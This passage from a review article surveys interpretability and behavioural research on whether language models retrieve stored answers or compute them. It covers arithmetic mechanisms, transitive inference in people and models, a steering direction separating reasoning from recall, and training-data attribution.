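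They suspect the model performs the rotation using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not find this step. The evidence that the model produces its answer from the helix for the sum is also weaker in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the 10-position dial will be active for all sums with the same last digit, and one that reads the line will be active over a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues describe both patterns. The size and last-digit paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be coarse and fine readings of a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while the other two studies describe the units that read those representations.

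Some features in Haiku, such as one for sums that begin with 9, can't naturally be described in terms of dials. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods.

The main disagreement is over whether the model has an algorithm, which affects how it should handle new inputs. Rotation should work for every pair of numbers the dials can represent, whereas a collection of separately learned patterns might have gaps anywhere. GPT-J gets about 20 percent of two-digit sums wrong and Llama 3.1 8B gets 2 percent wrong, but error rates don't settle the question because either a noisy rotation or gaps in the patterns could produce them. All three studies used models that were already trained, so none could withhold particular sums from training and test whether the mechanism still handled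 them.

They also used numbers that the models mostly process as single tokens. Some models process each digit separately, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that these models could do arithmetic differently, since people's written methods depend on separating digits.

Tests from 2026 extended this work to other kinds of prompt, though still in Llama 3 models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compared plain sums, word problems and Python code, and found a small core of neurons used for all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in each format but sometimes fails to activate it properly.

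That is probably right about the last stage of the calculation. But the copied activity comes from layers where a simple classifier can already detect the answer, so the repair may work partly by supplying that answer. The repair doesn't show that the earlier stages are shared. The same paper notes that Mamidanna and colleagues found a set of attention connections that carries the numbers forward in simple prompts but fails on word problems and code.

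### Recalling a fact in two steps

Recall can also involve several steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

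The model had therefore linked two stored facts. This counts as computation by the definition used here because the same steps work for another state. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that operates alongside these steps, so a single answer can draw on both a direct association and a chain of reasoning.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) argue for a cleaner separation, with recall in the earlier layers and reasoning in the later ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the components they linked to recall lowered performance by 15 percent on recall questions and 2 percent on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning components lowered performance by 3 percent on recall questions and 14 percent on reasoning questions.

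This is some evidence for partly separate components, but it rests on only 60 prompts. One of the reasoning questions states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in, which a model could answer from memory. The claim that recall happens in early layers and reasoning in late ones is even more doubtful, because the layers that consistently favoured recall range from 3 to 25, and those that favoured reasoning are 1, 2 and 18.

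### Removing weights that few inputs use

Merullo and colleagues separated abilities by how widely the model uses the weights behind them. Their edit, described earlier, barely affected logical reasoning, nearly eliminated recitation, and harmed mathematics somewhat more than factual recall.

The edit relies on curvature averaged across examples. A single memorized example has high curvature because its error rises sharply when certain weights change, but different examples depend on different directions in the weights. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, while another has a curvature of 50 for one memorized example and zero for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.05, so the direction used for memorizing is nearly flat on average.

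For each component of a weight matrix, Merullo and colleagues estimate the average curvature as

curvature ≈ λ × μ

where μ measures how strongly the layer's inputs use the component, and λ measures how strongly the model's error responds to its output. They kept the highest-scoring components until these made up 60 percent of the total, and removed the others.

Exact recitation of passages from the training data fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. For a separate set of famous quotations, it fell to 16.1 percent, compared with 60 percent for a rival method that uses examples of memorized text to learn what to remove. The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

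The harm was quite specific to arithmetic. On a hard multiple-choice exam, the model's score in mathematics dropped from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its score in computer science stayed at about 26 percent. This supports the view that arithmetic depends on narrow, specialised directions, and fits the finding that 1 or 2 percent of neurons account for most of the arithmetic computation.

But directions can be narrow without storing individual sums. The results for facts suggest that the ranking largely reflects how often the model uses a component. Accuracy on rare relations, such as who runs which company, fell by 78 percent, while many common relations barely changed. Sums are also rare in ordinary text, so a general adding mechanism might rank low even if the model used it for every sum. Merullo and colleagues accept that the helix could be such a mechanism. Ranking the components again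 using only arithmetic problems could test this. Directions that many sums share should then move up, while those used for individual sums should stay near the bottom.

The same edit corrected many of the wrong labels that image classifiers had memorized. Merullo and colleagues trained a network on photographs, a tenth of which had random labels. Before the edit, it gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6 percent of the mislabelled images and the true label for 10.5 percent. Afterwards, it gave the wrong label for 3.5 percent and the true one for 66.5 percent, although it had never seen the true labels for those images in training. The network had kept a general ability to recognise the images despite memorizing wrong labels for them.

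### Memorized errors built on correct sums

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied how this layering develops. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5 percent of them wrong answers. For instance, 3012 + 2473 might be labelled 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit was wrong, so the network couldn't produce the label by ordinary addition.

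By step 4,000, the network answered nearly all the mislabelled problems correctly, even though it was still being trained on the wrong answers. After about step 5,000, it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

The network still worked out the true sums. Du and colleagues applied its final output step to its earlier layers, to see what first digit it would have given if it had stopped there. After the second-to-last layer, this digit matched the true sum on about 50 percent of the mislabelled problems and the memorized answer on about 10 percent. After the last layer, the figures were about zero and 100 percent. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network almost always completed the true sum, so the memorized answer depended heavily on how the output began.

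Finding the correct sum inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a circuit for adding three numbers in which two attention heads strongly indicate an output but are causally redundant.

Du and colleagues therefore ran an intervention on a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by reasoning, a network must first identify Adam's mentor. It shouldn't need this step to repeat a memorized wrong answer. Yet when the researchers erased the mentor from the network's internal state, it became worse at giving both correct and memorized answers, though the effect on memorized answers was milder. The circuit for memorized answers also contained most of the circuit for correct ones.

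Du and colleagues found that neurons in the higher layers of the addition network had slightly shifted their usual patterns of activity to fit the wrong labels, and they call these shifts "outlier heuristics". The network had adapted the computation it already used for addition instead of storing the exceptions separately.

These were small networks that learned the rule first and had few errors to memorize. A network that memorizes first, as in grokking, has no working rule to build on, so its memories may take another form. Even so, networks can learn a general way of memorizing when there is no rule at all. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* trained models on random strings of zeros and ones, then switched to a new set. The models forgot the old strings but memorized the new ones faster, and the largest one-layer model learned some after a single presentation.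 Restoring the old feed-forward weights while keeping the new attention weights brought back part of the lost memory, so the attention layers had apparently learned to identify strings in a way that worked for both sets. A similar effect might explain why Attri and Guth's image networks needed fewer presentations per image when they had more images to memorize.

### Can we still speak of two strategies?

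We can distinguish retrieval from computation by asking what an answer depends on. A network that gives the incorrect answer 7143 for 3012 + 2473 must have stored something about that particular sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs a stored entry for 6 + 9 to answer 95 for 36 + 59, but it doesn't need one for the whole sum.

Retrieval and computation can each support the other, so the evidence does not support treating them as separate mechanisms inside the model. Haiku looks up 6 + 9 as a step in a computation, and another network uses Adam's mentor to recall a memorized wrong answer. All of a transformer's layers run on every input, and their contributions add up, so later layers can override a correct result from earlier ones. This differs from Logan's race, in which the first process to finish supplies the answer.

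This complicates the simple formula for a strategy mixture, which assigns separate accuracies to retrieval and computation. If the two share intermediate results, an input change that disrupts computation may also disrupt retrieval. Sharing can also help. Du and colleagues suggest that a network that has memorised a wrong answer may produce the correct one when retrieval fails, because it has already computed it. This fallback would not need a separate step to start the computation.

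## How does a trained model settle on a strategy for a given input?

A trained model may have learned the answer to a question and also be able to work it out. To see which it does, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave people, small transformers and language models the same kind of problem in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. The problem was transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. Most people know straight away that a windmill is larger than a toaster, though they have probably never compared the two. But if they read that Owen is taller than Zoe, Leo is taller than Max, and Max is taller than Owen, they may have to link the statements one by one to conclude that Leo is taller than Zoe.

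### Learned ranks or step-by-step reasoning

In the first strategy, which Russin and colleagues call geometric, the learner has stored a rank for each item and compares the two ranks. If the comparison is noisy, items with similar ranks are easy to confuse:

P(correct) = N(d/σ)

where *d* is the distance between the items in the order, σ is the amount of noise, and N is the area under the standard normal curve, as before.

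In the second strategy, which they call algebraic, the learner starts from one item and follows the given statements, or premises, until it reaches either the other item or the end of the order. (If it reaches the end first, the other item must be on the other side.) A longer search is more likely to run out of time, and the learner then has to guess:

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × P(search finishes in time)

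Russin and colleagues illustrate this with nine items, never asking about the two at the ends. They set the noise to 3 and let the search run for a random limit of one to five steps. Their assumptions give these accuracies:

| Distance | Learned ranks | Following the premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

Accuracy should therefore rise with distance when a learner uses stored ranks and fall when it follows premises.

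The better strategy depends on how often the same order comes up. Suppose that learning an order takes as much work as 160 comparisons, and that each question afterwards takes one comparison. Following the premises takes no work in advance but about 2.7 steps per question, the average distance between two of the seven items. Learning the order then takes less work overall after 96 questions. It therefore makes sense to learn the relative sizes of common objects, but not the heights of four strangers. This calculation shows which strategy is worth having, but not how a learner picks one when a question arrives.

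### The same pattern in people and models

In the human experiment, 40 adults learned which of seven pictures imaginary aliens preferred. They practised only neighbouring pairs, usually with on-screen clues about the order. One test then used the practised pictures with the clues masked, and another used new pictures with all the clues visible.

As predicted, accuracy rose with distance for the practised pictures and fell for the new ones. With new pictures, people took about 5 seconds to compare neighbours and 15 seconds for the most distant pair. With practised pictures, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds whatever the distance. Of the 40 people, 39 slowed with distance on the new pictures, but only 22 showed both accuracy trends. Each person answered 40 questions per test, so chance may explain some of the exceptions.

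People also seemed to change strategy during practice, as they do in alphabet arithmetic. In the first 50 trials, they made more mistakes when more pictures separated the two in question, but in the last 50 the number in between hardly mattered.

Russin and colleagues trained ten small transformers to solve such problems step by step, then trained them further on one fixed order. The networks showed the same two accuracy trends, and the number of steps they needed rose with distance for new orders but not for the learned one. But when the networks had learned to write the conclusion reached so far at each step, instead of repeating a premise, distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than close ones.

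The researchers also tested 22 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. The questions about familiar orders used facts such as the populations of countries. For new orders, the prompt ranked common first names by height or made-up cities by population. The models first answered without a chain of thought. Four knew too little about the familiar orders to be informative. Fifteen of the other 18 became more accurate with distance on familiar orders and less accurate with distance on new ones.

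The next test let the models reason for up to 1,024 tokens and measured how many tokens each needed to reach 90 percent of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models for which this number could be estimated, it was higher for new orders than for familiar ones and increased with distance.

### Why learned ranks are not rote recall

People practised only six of the 21 possible pairs of seven pictures, but they could also answer the other 15, and did best on the most distant ones. A table of practised pairs would have had no entry for those 15, so people must have stored something about each picture that they could use in new comparisons.

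Learned ranks therefore fall between retrieval and computation, because the model stores the ranks but can compare any two items in the order. This strategy transfers to new pairs of familiar items, but it fails for unfamiliar items and gives outdated answers when the order changes. Researchers could easily mistake it for step-by-step reasoning if their transfer test only recombined familiar items.

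People apparently also memorised some pairs. They were generally more accurate on practised neighbours than on unpractised pairs two places apart, the opposite of what ranks alone would predict.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

The two strategies give different answers if the prompt reverses a familiar order. Russin and colleagues trained another set of small transformers on trials where one order appeared 20 percent of the time, then gave them premises that reversed it. When the networks had to answer immediately, they mostly followed the learned order. With more reasoning steps, they followed the prompt more often, and distant pairs needed the most steps.

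The researchers' model of this conflict assumes that the learner answers from its stored ranks whenever its reasoning doesn't finish in time:

accuracy = F + (1 − F) × [1 − N(d/σ)]

where *F* is the chance that the reasoning finishes. With the same noise and time limits as before, this gives:

| Distance | No reasoning | One to five steps | Unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 78% | 100% |
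| 6 | 2% | 51% | 100% |

The learner falls back on memory when it can't finish working out the answer, which is the reverse of what people usually do. Cutting its reasoning short would therefore make it confidently use the old order rather than make random errors.

Reasoning helped only networks trained on enough variety. When every training trial used the same order, writing out extra steps did not help, even if nearly all the training examples included worked reasoning. The networks were trained to write out steps, but their training never required using those steps to handle a different order.

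The results for the language models were less clear-cut. Although they were instructed to rely only on the comparisons in the prompt, their direct answers were more accurate when the prompt matched the real order than when it reversed it, in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Reasoning for 1,024 tokens raised accuracy on reversed orders by at least 10 percentage points in 89 of the 110. But direct answers to reversed problems rarely fell far below chance, so learned knowledge seems to have interfered with the models' use of the prompt without replacing it completely, whereas in the small transformers it did.

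Stored knowledge can also enter the reasoning itself. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to reason about US states in reversed order of population. Its chain of thought linked two sets of premises by stating that Texas was larger than Kansas, which is true in reality but was not among the premises.

People were more willing to follow new information, at least when the instructions emphasised it. When the aliens' preferences were reversed on the screen, 72.5 percent of responses followed the screen. In a second experiment, 99 people read statements about the weights of animals and answered questions based on them. When the statements were in a shuffled order, people did worse on questions whose right answer contradicted the animals' real weights. For animals that weren't neighbours in the order, they got 56 to 61 percent of these questions right, compared with 83 to 87 percent when the right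 answer matched the real weights.

Another group saw only statements that matched reality. The typical person took 1.9 seconds to answer, compared with 10.3 seconds in the shuffled group. Many had evidently noticed that they could skip the statements and use what they already knew. Their choice of strategy depended on the other questions in the session as well as the current one. Rickard's experiment showed the same kind of effect, since people calculated the answers to familiar problems more often when new problems were mixed in.

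### Separate parts, but no visible switch

To find out what each strategy depends on, Russin and colleagues disabled parts of the networks. They first erased the direction in the internal states that represents an item's learned rank. This made direct answers about familiar orders much less accurate but left answers after reasoning largely intact. They then disabled two attention heads per network that read the relevant premises during reasoning, which had the opposite effect. Both interventions gave similar results in Qwen3-32B, where the researchers disabled 32 of 4,096 heads.

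The two strategies are therefore easier to separate here than ordinary and memorized answers were in Du and colleagues' networks, perhaps partly because the ranks are stored in the weights while the premises are in the prompt. The separation was less clear in the transformers from the first experiment, where disabling random heads while the networks learned the fixed order harmed their reasoning about new orders roughly as much as disabling the chosen heads.

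These interventions show what each strategy requires, but not what determines which one a model uses. In every network test, the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. They assume that a learner with both strategies will weigh the resources each one requires, but they didn't test whether the models would reason on their own when it was worthwhile.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

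One candidate for a switch comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave four open models questions that mainly require reasoning, such as maths problems, and questions that mainly require recall, such as the capital of a country. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the question, just before it began to answer, and calculated

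r = (average state for reasoning questions) − (average state for recall questions)

This difference, *r*, is a direction in the space of possible internal states. A question's position along it shows whether the model's state is more typical of reasoning or recall questions. Programming tasks, which need both, fell near the middle. In Llama 3 8B, the positions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with another model's ratings of how much reasoning each question required.

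Hong and colleagues then changed the state while the model was answering:

new state = old state + α × r

A positive α pushes the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. They pushed reasoning questions one way and recall questions the other, and accuracy improved on both parts of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Recall questions, before and after | Reasoning questions, before and after |
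|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% → 48.3% | 24.2% → 33.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 44.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% → 43.6% | 20.8% → 21.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% → 25.0% | 11.3% → 16.5% |

Gains on the other tests were mostly smaller. The results show that the direction affects answers and that the models' usual states were not always best for the question. But the researchers chose which way to push the models' states for each type of question, and tuned the strength on separate examples. A model that used this direction as a switch would have to make that choice itself.

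Some questions seemed to put a model in the wrong state. Llama 3 8B treated a question about the speed of sound as a reasoning problem. It argued that multiplying a sound's frequency by four would divide its speed by four, when frequency doesn't affect speed. After a push towards recall, it answered correctly. Hong and colleagues collected 184 such mismatched questions that the model had got wrong, and correcting the mismatch raised accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. Because the model had failed all of these questions, accuracy could only go up, and even a random push might have helped a little.

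GSM-Symbolic provides a more informative test. It takes problems from GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths questions, and changes details such as the numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt their performance more on the altered problems than on the originals. We'd expect this if the models had partly memorized the originals, but the originals could also just be easier.

In August 2026, *Beyond Fixed Directions* examined whether such a direction stays the same when a model is trained further. It compared a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version further trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. On 400 questions of similar length, a single direction separated reasoning from factual recall almost perfectly in each version, but the direction differed between the two. The cosine between them averaged about 0.45 across layers (an angle of roughly 63 degrees), whereas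 an unchanged direction would have a cosine of 1. Anyone who wants to monitor or steer a model this way should therefore find the direction again after each round of training.

In the reply, a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions could tell maths problems from trivia questions with 96 percent accuracy, so a direction that separates them may partly represent the topic. Hong and colleagues' interventions are some evidence that the direction is not purely superficial, but the reply has no comparable test. The reply shows that the direction moved in one model, which does not establish that the model began to solve problems differently.

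### Does forcing one method reveal a router?

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026) infer from another kind of experiment that models have an internal router, a process that picks a suitable method for each problem. They considered three ways to multiply. The standard written method works digit by digit. Decomposition splits a number, so that 47 × 36 becomes 40 × 36 + 7 × 36. Rounding suits problems like 49 × 51, which equals 50² − 1.

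Balter and colleagues trained small add-ons that make two Qwen3-VL models use one method at a time. They tested each of the three add-ons on the same 144 problems and compared the resulting 432 answers per model with the model's usual answers. In the smaller model, the add-ons changed whether the answer was correct in 114 cases, and 113 of those went from right to wrong. In the larger model, 117 of 121 changes were from right to wrong. They conclude that the models' own way of choosing a method works better than any single method.

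Forcing a method on a model should make its answers worse if it already chooses well, but clumsy extra training could make them worse even if it doesn't. Balter and colleagues included a control add-on that imitated the layout of worked solutions without teaching a particular method, and it also made answers worse far more often than better. They accept that the training may have disrupted the models more generally.

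The study also measured which method's opening words were most natural for each model. If a router were choosing the method, this preference should change to suit the problem, but it matched the intended method on only 28.5 to 34 percent of problems, about as often as picking one of the three at random. On average, both models favoured decomposition. These opening words may be a poor guide to what a model does internally, but the study offers little support for a router that works problem by problem. The case for one would be more convincing if forcing a well-suited method did clearly less harm than forcing an unsuitable one.

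### Can the question show whether the answer is stored?

A router that chose between retrieval and computation would need a signal of whether the model had stored a reliable answer. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in *Route to Remember* to combine two kinds of memory for AI assistants. One stored facts about a user in a small set of extra weights. The other kept written notes and searched them for each question, which is what engineers mean by retrieval.

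On 1,438 questions about eight simulated users, the weights gave the right answer 59.9 percent of the time and the search system 47.8 percent. The weights alone were right on 309 questions and the search system alone on 136. A perfect router would therefore have scored 69.3 percent. Fang and colleagues tried to get closer to that figure with several signals:

| Signal | What they found |
|---|---|
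| Similarity between the question and stored notes | Practically the same for right and wrong answers: 0.735 and 0.741 on average for the weights |
| A classifier using the question's wording and similarity scores | Improved accuracy by at most 0.9 points |
| Probability the model gives to a fixed refusal phrase | Detected questions that had no answer in the user's history, but not wrong answers |

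The last signal shows why a model's uncertainty can mislead. Fang and colleagues scored the signal by how often it correctly ranked a random pair of cases, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.918 for whether a question was answerable, but only 0.516 for whether the model would answer it wrongly. The model's state contained information about which kinds of facts the user had mentioned, but very little about whether the model could recall a particular fact.

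These limits apply to particular signals in one 9-billion-parameter model, tested on one type of memory, and other signals might work better. But the result makes it risky to predict a model's strategy from how familiar a question looks, because two similar questions can concern facts that the model has stored equally often but not learned equally well.

### Confidence, familiarity and fallback in models

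In Siegler and Shrager's model, a child counts when no stored answer is strong enough to meet a confidence criterion. Fang and colleagues' model seemed to do something similar, often declining to answer questions about facts the user had never given. But this depended on examples of declining in its training data. When they removed such examples from the training data for a simpler version of the weight memory, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88 percent to about 1 percent.

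Forgetting also did little to make the model decline more often. As the model learned from later conversations, it lost many of the older facts. After 100 more sessions, it still handled 88 percent of unanswerable questions correctly, but its overall accuracy had fallen from 59.9 to 32.6 percent. The share of invented or wrong answers rose from 33 to 52 percent, while the share of missing answers rose only from 7 to 16 percent. A working confidence criterion should have made the model decline much more often as it forgot.

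Confidence may be more useful once the model has written an answer. When Fang and colleagues set aside unanswerable questions, the average probability of the words in an answer predicted whether it was right with a score of 0.855 on the same scale. But this figure appears to come from a version with notes about the user in its prompt, so it may not apply to facts stored in the weights. Consistency could also mislead. On unanswerable questions, answers that came out the same every time were right only 40 percent of the time, because the model could repeat an invented detail exactly. Correct refusals varied more in their wording.

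Russin and colleagues' small transformers may have made an error similar to people's familiarity error. When the prompt reversed a learned order, the items were familiar but their relation was new, and the transformers gave the old answer, much as someone who has practised 24 × 36 may try to remember the answer to 24 # 36. However, the transformers had a stored order to use, while people had no stored answer to the new problem. A closer test would give models familiar items with no learned order.

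The language models did receive such items, which arranged common first names by height. Their accuracy fell with distance, as expected if they were following the premises. But if a model sometimes relied on retrieval, it would have no stored order to retrieve and would be guessing in those cases. This could lower its accuracy at every distance without changing the trend. Comparing accuracy on familiar and invented names might reveal such errors.

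Step-by-step reasoning clearly gives many models a fallback for questions they can't answer directly, but it is less clear that they use it when they need it. Russin and colleagues note that other studies have found that models trained to reason can balance accuracy against the effort of reasoning much as people do. That is evidence of some control over effort, but a model can spend more effort on hard problems without detecting that a particular memory is unreliable.

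Fang and colleagues added an external fallback. Their model first answers from its weights, then the system checks that answer against the written notes and produces a new one from the notes if they don't support the first. This raised accuracy from 59.9 to 66.1 percent, and to 99.4 percent on unanswerable questions. It also replaced some good answers with bad ones, and accuracy on questions involving conflicting information fell from 76 to 66 percent.

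## How can the strategy be identified without circular reasoning?

Suppose a model answers 100 exam questions correctly, and researchers then reword them. The model now gets 30 wrong, and the researchers conclude that it had retrieved those 30 answers. If they then claim that retrieval predicts failure on reworded questions, the claim is circular, because they defined retrieval as failure on reworded questions.

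Research on language models often comes close to circular reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) treats a fall in accuracy on reworded questions as the sign of memorization, and predicts no fall for a model that only reasons. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked models to design simple machines that recognise patterns in strings. Every model solved one problem and failed on another that added an ordering rule, and the paper concludes that the models' success on familiar tasks came from retrieving patterns. But the extra rule may simply make the problem harder, so a model that computes unreliably could fail on it too.

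If an edit changes a question's correct answer and a model still gives the original one, that is better evidence of retrieval than a wrong answer alone. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this idea, comparing edits that change a question's meaning with paraphrases that don't. Even then, the cause can be unclear. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered puzzles about unfamiliar languages and found answers that contradicted the altered text. The models might have memorized the published solutions or filled in what would be normal in a better-known language.

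To be useful for prediction, a diagnosis of the model's strategy has to be based on familiar inputs that the model gets right. Researchers can then test the diagnosis on inputs from outside the training distribution. The evidence for it can come from the training data, the model's internals or its behaviour.

### Counting phrases in the training data

If a model has stored an answer, its confidence in that answer might depend on how often the answer appeared in training. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this on Pythia, a family of models whose training corpus of about 207 billion tokens is public. Whole questions rarely appear in the corpus, so they paired short phrases from each question with phrases of similar meaning from its answer. In an example that Wang and colleagues give, the task is to translate a German sentence that begins with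 "Morgen", and the matching phrase is "Tomorrow". They then calculate

data probability = (count of "Morgen" and "Tomorrow" in the same document) / (count of "Morgen")

If "Morgen" appeared 1,000 times in the corpus and the pair appeared 200 times, the data probability would be 0.2. The researchers compare this with the probability that the model gives to "Tomorrow" when it translates the sentence. Their measure of distributional memorization is the rank correlation between the two probabilities over all the phrase pairs in a test.

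The correlation reached more than 0.35 for trivia questions and grew with model size. It was weaker for exam questions that depend on knowledge, where it shrank as models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or school maths problems, and larger models produced more translation pairs that appear nowhere in the corpus. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization for facts and more on generalization for translation and reasoning.

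The result for facts is convincing, but the maths result is weak evidence of computation because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the maths problems. A model that can't do a task may show no correlation with the training data whatever strategy it uses.

A positive correlation is also ambiguous. On all four kinds of task, the larger models did better on questions whose phrase pairs were more common, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more relevant training data could have improved generalization instead. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that Pythia's largest model completes common phrases more easily in general. A model that computes sums might likewise be more reliable on common numbers, and so appear to have stored the answers.

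In another experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions, one closer to the wording of the training text than the other. One Pythia model correctly answered 17 percent of trivia questions with the more familiar wording and 9 percent with the less familiar wording. On maths problems, the figures were 2.6 and 2.8 percent. This suggests familiar wording helps recall, although the two versions may also have differed in clarity.

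### Tracing an answer to training documents

Influence functions estimate how much a particular document contributed to an answer. The direct way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely, but this is far too expensive to do for every document. The usual approximation is

influence ≈ (gradient for the answer) · H⁻¹ · (gradient for the document)

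Each gradient measures how small changes in the weights would affect the model's error on that text, and H measures the curvature of the training error. The influence is high when learning the document would also make the answer more likely.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response.

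| Among the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer appears | 55% | 30% |
| Maths questions whose answer appears | 7.4% | 0% |

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one maths question tended to influence its answers to others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. This pattern was strongest for questions about the slope of a line. For all 20 of these, the 100 most influential documents for the 35B model included some that explained the calculation in code or mathematics. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap, and individual documents usually had more influence on the answers to them than on the answers to maths questions.

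The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the model might have retrieved its maths answers from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in the sample, but the documents containing them had little influence. They also tried questions that looked like the maths questions but needed no reasoning, and these mostly had no documents in common.

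Shared influence shows that a model learned something that applies to many problems, but this could be a heuristic. For example, a model that adds numbers without ever carrying would also have learned its method from many documents. Retrieval doesn't always depend on a few documents, either. For the 35B model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on maths questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it.

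Later work supports this caution. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that link the two halves of certain facts, such as Paris and France. It also removed sentences that mention just one half, unless that name was too common. Accuracy on these facts fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent. Even for facts that a model learned only when the removed sentences were included, just 19 percent of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves, while 66 percent mentioned one. The influence of training data on a stored fact can therefore be as diffuse as its influence on a procedure.

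Influence scores can still identify data that matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how small models learn 15 English grammatical constructions. For each one, they set aside sentences that directly contained the construction, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences and retrained the model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed a matched random group, typically by about 12 points. Where they could make the comparison, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction had less effect than removing the influential ones, perhaps because many similar sentences remained. Removing one source of a stored answer may likewise change little if the training data contain others.

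The result can also depend on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one family of methods may give an incomplete view of which training data mattered.

### Changing the model's internals

An intervention can show that a component contributes to an answer, but not what the component stores. For example, removing rarely used weights harms arithmetic, but this doesn't show that the model had stored the answers. Conversely, an answer that depends on steps from a computation is not necessarily computed, since Du and colleagues' networks used such steps to produce memorized wrong answers.

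*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that an intermediate result may exist only on the narrow set of inputs where researchers looked for it. A powerful search method can also find structure specific to those inputs.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a non-circular test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They first used familiar questions to find the part of Llama 3 8B's internal state that carries a key intermediate result. When the model answered a new question, they copied that part of its state into runs on familiar questions. If those runs then produced the same answer the model had given to the new question, that answer probably came from the usual mechanism, and the method predicted that it was right.

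This method was the best predictor under eight of the ten kinds of shift. In one task, the model judged whether an item's price fell between two limits, and the shift replaced dollar signs with lira signs. The method scored 0.856 at telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence (0.5 is guessing). Huang and colleagues think confidence is the better guide for tasks that mainly need memory, but their method did better under both shifts on one of their two such tasks.

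The method needs the model's internal state on each new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't forecast accuracy before the questions arrive. It predicts whether an answer is right, not whether the model retrieved it. States with large causal effects on answers don't always predict correctness well. Some in early layers predicted it poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

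*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares whole models instead of individual answers. Its score is high when an image classifier uses similar circuits for the same class in different visual styles, and different circuits for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style. The best measure based on similar activity, ignoring the connections behind it, reached 0.58. Two models can therefore have similar activity and still handle new inputs differently. Nobody has yet shown that such a score can separate retrieval from computation in a language model.

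### Cost and errors

Computation should take longer when a problem needs more steps, as it did for people counting through the alphabet. For models that write a chain of thought, researchers can count tokens instead of seconds. De Varda and colleagues compared these token counts with human response times on seven kinds of reasoning task and found correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 (*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, 2025). Long questions could inflate these correlations because they take longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) corrected for this and still found a clear relationship for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

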